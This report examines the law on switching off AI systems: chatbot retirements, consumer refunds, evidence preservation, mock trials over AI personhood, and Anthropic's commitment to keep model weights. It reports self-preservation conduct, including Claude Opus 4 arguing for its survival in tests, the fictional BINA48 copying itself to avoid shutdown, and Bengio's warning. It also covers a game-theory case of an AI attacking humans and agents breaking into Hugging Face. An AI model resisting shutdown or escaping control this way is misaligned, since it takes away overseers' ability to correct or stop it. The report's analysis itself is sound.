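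Some users were distraught. *Beijing Edict Leaves Chinese With Virtual Lovers Heartbroken* (NDTV Profit) reports that Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student who had exchanged 280,000 messages with her virtual boyfriend on Doubao, said she had felt unable to go on living. Such distress is a safety reason for giving users notice, a reason that does not arise with office software. While a companion service is running, Article 13 requires the provider to help a user who shows signs of self-harm and to contact a guardian or emergency contact, but the company no longer sees those signs once the service has ended.

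Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports that users protested on social media and that at least one joined a "rights-protection group". It mentions no lawsuit. Chinese consumer law lets customers who have paid in advance demand the service or a refund, but that does little for someone who designed a character for free. Doubao let users move their characters to the companion app Maoxiang, but one user who tried found advertisements there and a character that easily slipped out of its role.

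### GPT-4o's two removals

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers objected, and the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and some preferred GPT-4o's manner.

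On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o a second time, and it did so 15 days later, on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT but did not delete it. Software developers could still use it through the company's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

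OpenAI's terms for American consumers allowed all this. They promise advance notice and a refund of prepaid, unused services if the company discontinues them. But ChatGPT continued with newer models, so OpenAI could treat each removal as a change to the product, which the terms also permit. A subscriber's best argument may have been that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised plenty of notice before any later retirement after the company restored GPT-4o. A customer who kept paying because of that promise could argue that 15 days was not plenty. At $20 a month for the standard subscription, the claim would be worth very little.

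It is unclear whether any subscriber brought a legal claim over either removal. A claim could easily have gone unnoticed, because the terms send most disputes with American consumers to private arbitration or small-claims court and rule out class actions. The terms also cap damages at $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever is greater, so someone who had subscribed all year could recover at most $240.

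The best-known lawsuits over GPT-4o are seven that users and bereaved families filed against OpenAI in California in November 2025, alleging that the model had reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. Those claims could cost OpenAI far more than refunds to disappointed subscribers, so liability gave the company more reason to retire the model than to keep it. OpenAI's stated reason for retiring it, however, was low use.

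### Notice, refunds and continued function

American law has no general rule on how a company must end a consumer digital service. A company can face legal action for deceiving customers, for instance by selling annual subscriptions to a product it has already decided to close. The Federal Trade Commission, the main national consumer regulator, can also act against unfair practices. In 2016 its staff investigated Nest, a maker of smart-home devices, for shutting down the service that the Revolv hub needed to work. The hub had sold for about $300. The staff closed the case partly because few people had bought the hub and Nest was offering full refunds.

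The European Union gives consumers more rights. Its 2019 directive on digital content covers paid services and many that consumers get in exchange for personal data. If a company makes a change that harms a customer's use of the service more than slightly, it must explain the change reasonably far in advance. The customer then has at least 30 days to cancel for free and get a refund for unused time. Customers who cancel can also ask for material they created, which might include the written description of a companion's character. An EU subscriber who used ChatGPT mainly for GPT-4o would have had a fair argument for these rights.

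EU law also leaves room for urgent action. The notice rule applies to changes that go beyond keeping the service up to the required standard, which includes security. Removing a dangerous model could therefore fall outside the rule, although a customer might reply that the standard also includes continuity. An older directive on unfair terms treats a company's right to end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice as suspect, unless there are serious grounds. The Data Act has the same exception.

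Keeping a service running is the most demanding remedy, and consumer law rarely requires it. Under the 2019 directive, a company can refuse to restore a service if doing so would be impossible or disproportionately expensive, which leaves the customer with a price reduction or a refund. The Stop Killing Games campaign began after Ubisoft closed the servers for its racing game *The Crew* in 2024, which made the game unplayable even for people who had bought it. In January 2026 the organisers submitted a European citizens' initiative with almost 1.3 million verified signatures. It would require publishers to leave games playable when support ends. The European Commission must formally answer an initiative with that much support, but it does not have to propose a law. Publishers could comply without running servers forever, by releasing software that lets players host the game themselves. For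 a chatbot, the equivalent would be to release the model's weights. That might suit a harmless companion whose maker had lost interest, but it would make a dangerous model almost impossible to withdraw.

### The price of an orderly ending

Running a chatbot through a notice period can be expensive. Character.AI, an American companion company with about 12 million monthly users, was losing $8m to $9m a month when it sought bankruptcy protection in October 2026. *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, cites Reuters for these figures. At that rate, an extra month of service would cost about 70 cents per user. Refunds could also cost millions. If 500,000 subscribers pay $10 a month and have half a month left on average, the company owes them $2.5m.

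Such sums are seldom a reason for a company to abandon a retirement, though they do make careful planning worthwhile. Customers' anger was a bigger obstacle for OpenAI and delayed GPT-4o's retirement by six months. OpenAI's legal duties would probably have required only notice and small refunds.

These duties also depend on the company having money. Character.AI expected to complete a sale by early December and might close if no viable buyer appeared. Disney had offered $20m to license some of the company's intellectual property, but that alone would not keep the characters running. Subscriptions kept renewing in the meantime. American bankruptcy law ranks consumers who have prepaid above ordinary creditors, for up to $3,800 each, but a court cannot keep a chatbot running if nobody will pay for the computers.

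In an emergency, a company can meet most of its obligations to users after it has stopped the model. Doubao's characters stopped responding on 15 July, but their creators could still export conversations for three months. A company can also pay refunds after the shutdown. Only a chance to say goodbye has to come before it. That chance mattered a great deal to some of Doubao's users, but it is a weak reason to keep a harmful chatbot running.

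## Court orders to preserve or delete AI data and models

A company facing a lawsuit may have to keep users' conversations for years. In 2025, an American court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had asked it to delete. The order limited what OpenAI could delete but did not stop it from switching off a model.

### The order against OpenAI

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming that the companies had copied its articles to train AI models and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to examine ChatGPT's output logs, the stored records of users' conversations, to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work.

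OpenAI normally kept a conversation until the user deleted it, then erased it from its systems within 30 days. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, declined to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not say in its later filings whether it would do so without an order.

In an *Order* on 13 May, Wang (2025) told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Three days later, in a further *Order* (2025), she refused to reconsider. She worried about a hypothetical user who had read *Times* articles through ChatGPT without paying, heard about the lawsuit and deleted the evidence.

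OpenAI (2025) formally objected that the order forced it to break its promises to hundreds of millions of people, who used ChatGPT for anything from household budgets to trade secrets. It argued that the tens of billions of conversations it already kept were more than enough for a representative sample. It also said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant, and had no evidence that people who copied articles were more likely to delete their chats.

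The percentage is less persuasive than it sounds, because the remaining 0.006% of ten billion conversations would be 600,000. OpenAI had a better argument about businesses that used its models through its programming interface. Those businesses could not select individual records for deletion, so Wang's worry did not apply to them. The district judge, Sidney Stein, nevertheless upheld the order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had infringed copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

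The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API use, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or business customers with agreements under which OpenAI did not store their prompts. OpenAI kept the saved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. At a hearing in May, Wang said the order was "not forever" and the chats would not become public, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

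OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months, because the two sides agreed to end it. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) required OpenAI to keep what it had already saved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI still had to save new logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named, mostly news sites.

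OpenAI could still withdraw its models during those months. It first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, while the order was in force.

### The duty to keep evidence

American law requires a company to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if no judge has ordered it to. Under *Zubulake v UBS Warburg*, a 2003 decision the publishers rely on, the company must suspend its routine deletion and tell staff to keep anything relevant, an instruction known as a "litigation hold". The company must take reasonable steps in proportion to the case, but it usually does not have to save everything.

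The penalties for losing electronic evidence come mainly from Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure.

| What the company did | What its opponent has to show | What the court can do |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to take reasonable steps to keep the evidence | Nothing can replace the evidence, and its loss harms the opponent's case | Repair the harm, for example by barring the company from using related evidence |
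| Destroyed the evidence to keep it from the opponent | Nothing can replace the evidence, and the company intended to deprive the opponent of it | Tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable, or decide the case against the company |
| Disobeyed a preservation order | The company broke the order | Impose similar penalties, award legal costs or find the company in contempt |

In *Hoffer v Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court in New York confirmed that carelessness is not enough for the penalties in the middle row. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

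OpenAI may still face such penalties. In July 2026 the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) accused it of deleting billions of conversations after the *Times* sued and of continuing to delete some after Wang's order. They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the 20 million conversations in an agreed sample because it had deleted the originals. They also say it compressed tens of billions of other conversations into a form that nobody could search. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the full logs would have shown substantial copying.

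An OpenAI spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). On 14 August the company argued in court that it had not violated the order, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). The publishers' public filing blacks out much of the testimony they rely on, so outsiders cannot judge how strong their case is. The dispute is about how OpenAI handled stored records, and the publishers do not ask for a penalty for switching anything off.

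### Stopping an agent without losing the evidence

In an invented example, a wholesaler uses an AI agent to manage its invoices. At 2 a.m. the agent begins to corrupt payment records, at a rate of 200 a minute. If the operator simply ends the program, the damage stops, but the operator might lose:

- the running state, meaning whatever was in the computer's working memory, including the half-finished task;
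- the log of the agent's last few actions, if the software had not yet written it to permanent storage;
- the agent's memory, meaning the notes it keeps between tasks, if they were on a rented machine that the cloud host wipes after use.

The stored weights normally survive a halt. Engineers who have the weights and a complete log can also reconstruct much of the running state, because a language model computes that state from the text it has received. They cannot recover log entries that the software never saved.

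The operator can usually avoid the conflict by taking steps in the right order. It first revokes the agent's passwords and cuts its network connection, which protects the payment records within seconds. If the agent stays connected while the operator copies the data, and copying takes six minutes, the agent will corrupt another 1,200 records. The operator then freezes the machine, copies its memory and disks, and shuts it down. Finally, it suspends automatic deletion and writes down who made the decision and why.

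Sometimes the operator cannot isolate the agent and has to end the program at once. A court would be unlikely to penalise the operator for losing the running state, because ending the program would be a reasonable response to continuing damage. The wholesaler would also have to show that other records could not replace the lost information.

The closest precedent is probably *Columbia Pictures v Bunnell* (2007), a copyright case against a file-sharing site. The court ruled that data held only briefly in a server's working memory could be evidence, and ordered the site's operators to start saving it. It did not penalise them for not saving the data earlier, because they had believed in good faith that they had no duty to. A court could therefore require an AI operator to preserve the state of a running system, but is unlikely to impose a severe penalty if the operator loses it while responding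 in good faith to an emergency.

The risk of a penalty is greater in the days after the halt. Engineers may want to wipe the affected machines and reinstall a clean version, or a 30-day deletion schedule that nobody suspended may erase the logs. By then the operator has had time to make copies and has good reason to expect a claim, so the loss is much harder to excuse.

Records can survive a chaotic incident. Perez notes that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, were able to study more than 70,000 messages the agents had exchanged. None of the forty laws, standards and policies he surveyed fully specifies what an operator must preserve when it stops a system, so most operators have to work this out from the general duty. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, includes a rule on preserving weights.

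Keeping the weights costs little. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which cost roughly $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Protecting the file from thieves costs far more, but a developer already has to protect it while the model is in service. Some developers intend to keep old weights anyway, as Anthropic has promised to do with its retired models.

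American evidence law also gives some protection to a company that decides to switch off an AI system. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally cannot use a later safety measure, such as withdrawing a model, to prove that the company was negligent. Courts usually do not extend this protection to the company's internal investigation. The logs a company saves may therefore help plaintiffs, which gives the company a motive to delete them but not to leave the system running.

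### Orders to destroy models

Regulators sometimes require deletion rather than preservation. Everalbum, a California company, used customers' pictures from its photo-storage app, Ever, to develop face-recognition software. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had deceived customers about this and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts.

The settlement, the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, gave Everalbum 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete any model or algorithm developed even partly from the biometric data of Ever's users. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, called the requirement to delete models an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest. He contrasted it with the FTC's settlements with Google and Facebook, which had paid $170m and $5bn respectively but kept the algorithms they had built.

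The FTC alleged that Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had unfairly used facial recognition on shoppers. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned the company from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. It separately required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected, and any models derived from them, within 45 days. Everalbum's order, by contrast, did not expressly forbid the company to use its models for other business customers during the 90 days before deletion.

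Everalbum and Rite Aid both had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Neither order required an outside inspector to watch the deletion or search for remaining copies. The FTC could question Everalbum's staff and demand its records, but this might not reveal a copy that someone had hidden or forgotten. Rite Aid also had to tell the companies that had received its images or models to delete them, and forward their replies to the FTC. Rite Aid did not have to trace copies held by government bodies.

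A sworn statement that a model has been deleted is probably enough when the company has little use for the model and would risk prosecution by lying. It is less reliable when the model is worth billions of dollars and an employee could take a copy out on a few small drives. A regulator that ordered such a model destroyed because it was dangerous would need an independent way to check that no copies remained.

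A deletion order can also conflict with the duty to preserve evidence. The order against Everalbum let the company keep material it needed for pending litigation if it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. Once the legal need ended, the company had 30 days to delete the material and submit another sworn statement. The order against Rite Aid required deletion "unless prohibited by law", which has much the same effect.

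### When stopping and deletion cannot be separated

Evidence law restricts deleting AI systems far more than it restricts stopping them, but a few systems are hard to stop without destroying evidence. One is a model that keeps learning while it runs and holds its latest weights only in working memory. Halting it would erase the version that caused the harm, unless the operator had regularly saved copies. Another is a system on a stolen or distant device that the operator can stop only by wiping the device remotely. If the device is doing serious damage, wiping it is reasonable, especially if the operator keeps duplicate logs elsewhere.

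The hardest case is a model that its developer considers too dangerous to store even when switched off, because someone could steal the weights and use them to cause a disaster. If the weights are relevant to a lawsuit, the developer should ask the court before deleting them. The developer could let the other side's expert test the model before it is deleted, or offer to keep the weights encrypted and offline, with the key divided among several people.

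American law already lets the government destroy some evidence that is dangerous to keep. Federal agents who seize a large quantity of illegal drugs can usually destroy most of it after giving prosecutors 60 days' notice, and keep a sample for trial. A model's weights could not be sampled this way, because a fragment would not behave like the whole. The best substitute would be a thorough record of tests, but it might not answer a question the other side raised later.

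A developer may also have no time to ask the court first. If intruders are copying the weights, disconnecting the storage stops them just as effectively as erasing it, and erasing it does nothing about the copies they have already taken. A developer that erased the only copy would have to explain why it could not have disconnected the storage instead. If it acted in good faith and no order covered the weights, the court could repair the harm to the other side but could not tell the jury to presume that the weights were unfavorable to the developer. If a preservation order did cover them, the developer could be in contempt even if its fears about the model were justified.

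## Could an AI system sue to stay on?

In September 2003, at an International Bar Association conference in San Francisco, a lawyer representing a company's computer asked a mock court to stop the company from disconnecting it. The case was about whether a machine could have a claim of its own. In real lawsuits over stopping AI, people and companies have sued over their own losses.

### The BINA48 hearing

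The lawyer was Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur and satellite communications pioneer. In the fictional case, described in *Man and the Machines* (Soskis, 2004), a company built a computer called BINA48 to replace the staff on its telephone helplines. The computer could think for itself and respond to callers' feelings. It scanned confidential memos and found a plan to shut it down and use its parts in a new model. It then emailed several lawyers for help and offered to pay them with money it had earned as an online researcher.

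Rothblatt asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have kept BINA48 running until a full trial. She pointed to Californian laws on patients on life support and to laws against animal cruelty, and argued that unplugging a self-aware computer would be battery (unlawful physical contact). According to Rothblatt's later summary in *Plaintiff's Brief* (2006), the petition also claimed that the harm was imminent, that money could not repair it, and that a delay would cost the company little because BINA48 was still doing its job.

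Marc Bernstein, arguing for the company, accepted that a fully conscious computer might deserve some legal protection. But he asked whether people would next have to become the guardians of sufficiently complex toasters, and he said Rothblatt had shown only that BINA48 could simulate consciousness, so it was still the company's property.

The audience, acting as the jury, sided overwhelmingly with BINA48, but Joseph McMenamin, the lawyer playing the judge, overruled the jury. He did not think any legislature had given a computer standing, which is the right to bring a particular case, and he doubted that a court could do so on its own. But he put the order on hold so that BINA48's lawyers could appeal, according to the ruling quoted by Fonseca-Klein in *Charlie Fairfax v. BINA48, (MD Ala. 2006)*. The Law Gazette reported that the company could not turn off the computer in the meantime.

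BINA48 therefore lost the case but stayed on. McMenamin only put the refusal on hold, which would not legally forbid anyone from switching BINA48 off. A real judge would have needed to issue a separate injunction lasting until the appeal was decided. American judges sometimes grant one to the losing party if the appeal raises a serious question and the harm would be irreversible. Appeals often take a year or more, so even a weak claim could keep a system running for that long.

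Rothblatt tried again at a mock hearing in Florida in December 2005. This time she also relied on the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans slavery, and the Fourteenth, which guarantees due process and equal protection. One of the two judges, David Silverman, would again have denied standing. He thought advocates for conscious machines could not expect to win in court until voters changed their minds and the law followed.

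### What a real court would need

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties and to sue in one's own name. Companies have it, so it is not limited to humans. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament gave it to the Whanganui River and created an office, held by two people, to speak for the river. No legislature is known to have granted legal personhood to an AI system.

A statute can also let a claimant sue without making it a person for every purpose. In *Cetacean Community v Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued in the name of the world's whales and dolphins over the US Navy's use of sonar. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the Constitution does not prevent Congress from authorising a suit by an animal, but that Congress had not done so in the environmental statutes the lawyer relied on. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably authorise a suit by an AI system, but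 it has not done so.

The claimant also has to show an injury. Deletion would be the easiest form of switching off to present as an injury. A court might find that a halted system had lost only time. BINA48 had a better argument because the company planned to take the machine apart.

But a court would first have to accept that the system has interests that can be harmed. Soskis describes proposals to settle this with a version of the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a computer from a person through written conversation. This would not answer Bernstein's objection, because a model trained on human writing can produce a moving plea for its life whether or not it feels anything. Lawrence Solum, an American law professor who examined the question in 1992, thought people's everyday experience of AI should decide it. If he is right, users' attachment to models such as GPT-4o may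 eventually matter more than expert evidence.

Somebody must also be entitled to speak for the system. American courts let a "next friend" sue on behalf of someone who cannot, such as a child, but generally expect the next friend to be devoted to the claimant's interests and to have a significant relationship with them. An AI system could write to a lawyer itself, as BINA48 did. But anyone who controls the system's instructions could change what it writes, and two copies of the same model might ask for opposite things.

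A customer who wants a system kept on can avoid all these problems by suing in their own name, as Nayara did when Microsoft cut off its email. Such a claim protects the customer's interest in the service, so the operator can usually satisfy the claim with money or a substitute.

### The elephant at the Bronx Zoo

Courts have already ruled on a case brought for a non-human whose intelligence nobody disputed, an elephant called Happy who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, asked New York's courts to move her to a sanctuary, using habeas corpus, a centuries-old procedure for freeing people from unlawful detention. The state's highest court refused in June 2022 by five votes to two, according to the ABA Journal's *Happy the elephant isn’t a person entitled to freedom from detention*.

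DiFiore (2022) wrote for the majority in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* that habeas corpus protects humans because they are human. An animal's intelligence, emotions or capacity to direct its own life did not make it eligible. On this view, an AI system could lose a habeas case even if its lawyer proved beyond doubt that it was conscious.

DiFiore also tied personhood to duties. Elephants cannot take on legal obligations, whereas companies can, and companies are constructs through which humans act. This argument is weaker against AI, because a capable system might keep to a contract and pay damages from an account. But it would still be hard to punish, and whoever controlled the account could empty it.

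The majority's fear of disruption applies more strongly to AI than to elephants. DiFiore worried about farming, pet ownership and medical research, and saw no clear test for which species could sue or who could sue on their behalf. One AI model may run as thousands of copies at once, and users end conversations with it all day. A court would have to decide whether the claimant was the model, one copy or one conversation.

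Happy's lawyers asked only for someone else to look after her. An AI system that sued to stay on would be asking a court to make its operator keep supplying computers and electricity, which is a larger demand.

Judge Wilson, one of the two dissenters, would have weighed how much the zoo and society benefited from Happy's confinement against how much she would benefit from release. An operator that had stopped a dangerous AI system should usually win under such a test, but it would have to prove the danger to a judge, whereas under the majority's approach the case would end before that stage.

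Other American courts agree with the majority. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court rejected the same group's attempt to free five elephants from a zoo in Colorado Springs. The law firm Duane Morris' *Colorado Supreme Court Concludes (Unsurprisingly) That Elephants Aren’t Persons* quotes the court as saying that "every one" of the group's habeas petitions had failed for the same or very similar reasons. These rulings concern only habeas corpus and do not bind a court asked for an ordinary injunction, but they suggest that judges will leave such a large change to legislatures, as McMenamin did in 2003.

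### A company with no human members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has described a route that does not require anyone to recognise the AI system as a person. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and later work, he argued that American company law may already let software control a company. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a common type of American business whose owners are called members. Bayern's method has four steps:

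1. A person sets up an LLC as its only member.
2. The operating agreement, which is the company's private rulebook, commits the company to do whatever the software decides.
3. The person transfers money and other property to the company, which could include the servers that run the software.
4. The person resigns, which leaves a company with no members.

The software would still have no rights of its own, but the company could own property, make contracts and sue. The claims the company could bring after a shutdown would depend on who had stopped the software.

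| Who stops the software | The company's likely claim | Main weakness of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger who disables servers the company owns | Interference with property; perhaps a computer crime | The stranger may have acted to prevent a disaster |
| A cloud host that rents it the computers | Breach of contract | The host's terms probably allow suspension |
| The developer that licensed the model to it | Breach of the licence | The developer may have reserved a right to withdraw the model |
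| A public authority with an emergency order | A challenge to the order | The authority needs only a valid legal power |

The claim in the first row is the strongest, but few companies that use AI own the computers it runs on. Even for those that do, the law does not protect property absolutely. In 1849 the chief magistrate of San Francisco, John Geary, had a house blown up to stop a fire from spreading. The California Supreme Court held in *Surocco v Geary* (1853) that he did not have to compensate the owner, because the danger to the public justified destroying the house. Someone who disabled a server to stop an AI system from causing a disaster could use the same defence, but would need to show that the danger was real and immediate.

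Lawyers disagree about whether the four steps work. Under a model law for LLCs published in 2006, which many states have adopted in some form, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern had misread the statutes, which he said were written for LLCs that have members. No court is known to have decided the point. Scherer's reading seems closer to what the legislators intended, but Bayern's has some support in the text, because the 90-day rule is not on the model law's list of rules that an operating agreement may not change.

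The argument may matter less than it seems, because a willing human can achieve much the same result. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could control several kinds of company. He considered this dangerous, since such a company could commit crimes without any human to punish. He also doubted that states would prevent it, because they compete for company registration fees.

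The company would still depend on people in court. American federal courts require a company to appear through a licensed lawyer, who would have to be satisfied that the software's instructions were the company's. A judge could also appoint someone to take over the company's affairs. An operator could therefore fight such a lawsuit in several ways, but the court would not turn the company away at the start, as happened with Happy.

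### The case for some rights

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that giving advanced AI systems rights would protect people. They mean future systems that make long-term plans and have goals that conflict with human goals. Humans would have reason to shut down or permanently constrain such a system, and the system would have reason to disable the humans first.

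A simplified version of the argument uses invented scores. In each cell, the first number is the outcome for humans and the second is the outcome for the AI system.

| | The AI leaves humans alone | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave the AI alone | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| Humans attack | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the AI does, humans score higher by attacking: 8 instead of 5 if it leaves them alone, and 2 instead of 0 if it attacks. The AI faces the same payoffs. Both sides therefore attack and score 2, although each would score 5 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

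Salib and Goldstein would change the scores by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over wrongs done to them. Humans and AI systems could then trade, and both would lose that trade in a conflict. If trade adds 6 to each side's score when both are peaceful, peace is worth 11 to each, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 8. They think only banning needless cruelty to AI systems would do little for safety, because it would give neither side a reason to keep cooperating.

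Even with trade, however, a side in the example that expects an attack does better by attacking, since it scores 2 instead of 0. Peace lasts only while each side trusts the other, and the AI would have to believe that courts would uphold its rights against the humans who wrote the law. The argument also assumes that humans cannot keep control of the system. If they have a reliable off switch, they have much less need to bargain.

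Writers on AI welfare start from the interests an AI system might have. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have goals of a kind that matters morally. They ask companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. These steps don't require a right to sue, and a company could take all of them and still keep the power to switch a model off.

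### The fear that rights would block shutdown

In a December 2025 interview with the *Guardian*, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop modern AI, objected to granting AI systems rights. He said that some models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that granting them rights might mean people are not allowed to shut them down.

A lawsuit could delay a shutdown long enough for an AI system to copy or move itself elsewhere, a risk that Rothblatt's fiction illustrates. In the story for the 2005 hearing, BINA48 loses its Californian appeals, learns that the company is about to decommission it, and copies itself to a second computer in Florida. In the 2006 sequel described by Fonseca-Klein, an owner threatens to unplug BINA48 and accuses it of taking $10m from him, and it moves itself to online storage. The stories present these moves as attempts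 to survive, but for an operator they would be the emergency that an off switch exists to prevent.

Rights could also let companies avoid responsibility. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people might use an artificial legal person as a shield, leaving victims to sue something that nobody could effectively hold to account. Soskis reported the ethicist Wendell Wallach's similar concern that companies might encourage belief in their machines' autonomy to escape liability. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU might eventually give the most advanced robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed a letter opposing the idea, and the EU did not adopt it.

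The objection about shutdown is convincing against a right to stay on, but less convincing against giving AI systems any rights at all. The law can grant one right without granting another. As DiFiore noted, companies can own property but cannot use habeas corpus. A legislature that accepted Salib and Goldstein's argument could let an AI system hold money and enforce contracts while barring any injunction against shutting it down. The system, or a fund set up for it, might then recover damages if someone shut it down without good reason.

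Such a compromise would still make stopping the system more expensive. In the earlier worked example, the system would join the customers as a possible claimant, which would raise the operator's expected damages. A system with property could also hire lawyers and lobby for stronger protection. And compensation might mean little to a system that remained switched off, so the compromise would weaken the incentive that Salib and Goldstein want to create.

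### State laws that deny AI personhood

Several American legislatures have addressed the question without waiting for a court. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have laws in force, and Ohio's legislature received a broader bill in September 2025.

| State | Main words on AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | The term "person" "does not include" AI | Law since 2023 |
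| Utah | A governmental entity may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI | Law since 2024 |
| Ohio (House Bill 469) | AI systems are "nonsentient entities" | Bill; lapses if not passed by the end of 2026 |

The three laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment. They are a response to campaigns for the rights of rivers and elephants as much as to AI. In those states, a judge could dismiss a petition like BINA48's without asking whether the computer was conscious.

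None of the three blocks Bayern's route. North Dakota's definition of a person still includes an "organization", and a company without members would claim its rights as an organisation. The Ohio bill comes closer, because it would forbid an AI system to own property or to act as a company's director, officer or manager. But the company could reply that it owned the property itself and only followed the software's advice. A simpler fix would be to require every company to be controlled by a human or another accountable organisation.

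These laws remove an obstacle that no operator is known to have faced. They do not affect customers' claims or set rules for who may stop an AI system and when. A state also cannot prevent Congress from creating a federal right for AI systems. The Ohio bill would declare that AI systems are not sentient, which would settle the legal question in that state regardless of what researchers later discovered.

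### Keeping the weights of retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic voluntarily committed to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It can still retire these models, so the commitment partly separates stopping a model from destroying it. Anthropic explained that it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them to customers rise roughly in proportion to the number offered.

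Anthropic gave both safety and welfare reasons. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had argued for its survival when faced with replacement, and it sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour when it had no acceptable way to object. The company hoped that a less final form of retirement would give models less reason to resist. It also mentioned users who value a particular model, researchers who want to study old ones, and the possibility that models have morally relevant interests.

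Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then drew up a standard process and published guidance for those users. The interviews do not establish that the model had real preferences, because a model's answers depend on its training and on how someone asks.

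Keeping the weights would also help an operator oppose an injunction, because a shutdown is harder to call irreparable when the operator can restart the model. A judge unsure about a system's moral status could allow the shutdown but order the operator to keep the files. In the BINA48 case, this would have meant storing the computer's memory and software before reusing its parts. That would not have fully satisfied Rothblatt's client, which also objected in the email to changes that would affect its personality.

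The commitment has limits as a legal safeguard. It is a unilateral promise that Anthropic could change and that a retired model cannot enforce. It does not cover models that the company abandons in training. If Anthropic went bankrupt, creditors might want to sell the weights, which would be valuable property. In January 2026 Anthropic described an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement, so a valid order to delete a model would override the commitment.

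## Laws that would require an off switch

No AI system has a legal right to stay on, but most operators have no legal duty to be able to switch one off. Lawmakers in Sacramento, Brussels, Washington and London have written rules that would impose such a duty for some systems. The rules mainly aim to make shutdown possible and to compel it. None of the four texts gives immunity to an operator that shuts down a system, and only one mentions compensation.

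### Stopping duties already in force

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies for three kinds of binding rule: a public authority's power to order an AI system stopped, a company's duty to stop one, and a duty to build systems so that they can be stopped. The seven with at least one such rule are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Korean laws, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and two sets of Chinese measures, one of them on companion chatbots. Some have not yet taken full effect.

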